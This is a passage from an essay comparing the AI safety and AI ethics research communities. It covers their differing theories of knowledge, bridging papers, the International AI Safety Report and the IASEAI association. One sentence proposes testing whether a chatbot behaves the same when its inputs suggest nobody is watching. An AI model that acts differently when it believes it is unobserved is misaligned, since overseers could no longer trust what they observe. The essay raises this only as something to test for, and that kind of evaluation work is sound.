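Johnson traces the split to two theories of knowledge. In her account, safety researchers lean towards functionalism and judge a system by what it does. Ethics researchers lean towards constructivism and see knowledge, including a test score, as something people produce in particular circumstances. This distinction helps explain why a safety researcher might take the ratings for granted. It fits interpretability research less well, since that work tries to find out what happens inside a model to produce its behaviour.

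Researchers from both communities could keep separate scores for groups that disagree, and train the chatbot to explain both options and ask the girl whether she would be safe. They could then test whether it still did so when its inputs suggested nobody was watching. Some projects already do part of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe one that tried to align a language model by having members of the public deliberate about how it should behave. They class it as coexistence rather than bridging because it engaged little with the main concerns of AI safety.

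### Should they join?

The two communities have one reason to cooperate in that a remedy for one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech have made language models more biased against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have judged those methods successful. Both communities also complain that standard tests often fail to measure what they are supposed to, and they could work together on better ones.

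The two communities also have good reasons to stay separate. Each can pursue ideas that a joint committee would have rejected, and open confrontation can expose assumptions that would go unchallenged if they were cooperating politely. People who regard alignment research as a cover for building dangerous systems, as Gebru and Torres do, have reason not to endorse it by taking part. Much of the work can also be done without the other community. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust to attacks or unusual inputs, probably because people can do most of that work without settling any moral question.

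Even when both communities take part, the result may not cover both sets of concerns. Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley Park summit to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Kasirzadeh and Sayash Kapoor were among the writers, and the senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as Arvind Narayanan. The first edition, in 2025, covered more of AI ethics, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, though it keeps some present harms, including fraud, sexual images made without consent and effects on jobs.

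Bengio and colleagues explain that the narrower scope complements other assessments, such as those of a new United Nations scientific panel. Dividing the work this way makes sense for subjects that have little to do with each other, such as biological weapons and copyright. It works less well for the teenager's question, because one body might examine whether the chatbot is honest and another whether its advice is fair, with nobody checking both.

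The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a more deliberate attempt to bring the communities together. It became a nonprofit in November 2024 and has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* lists Hinton and Russell among the speakers, along with Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the well-known critique of large language models with Gebru. CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since become an affiliate. The second conference, in February 2026, included a workshop on working across disciplines that the German research centre DFKI helped to organise.

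This shows that prominent people from both communities will attend the same conference and support the same organisation, but not that they will do research together. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items, including one on privacy in language models and another on which tasks people want robots to do. Either could have come from one community alone. Roytburg and Miller, who address their paper partly to the association's members, point out that even the association's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks with reviewers from both fields.

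The association's funding may also make some ethics researchers wary. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence, published a recommended grant of $1.95 million for the association's general support (Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026)). The money may come without conditions, but the association could more easily show its independence if civil rights foundations contributed a similar share.

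Cooperation on particular problems looks more promising than a full merger. A researcher most concerned about extinction and one most concerned about discrimination could build the teenager's chatbot together without agreeing on which matters more. In a merged field, they would have to settle that question every time they divided up jobs and grants.
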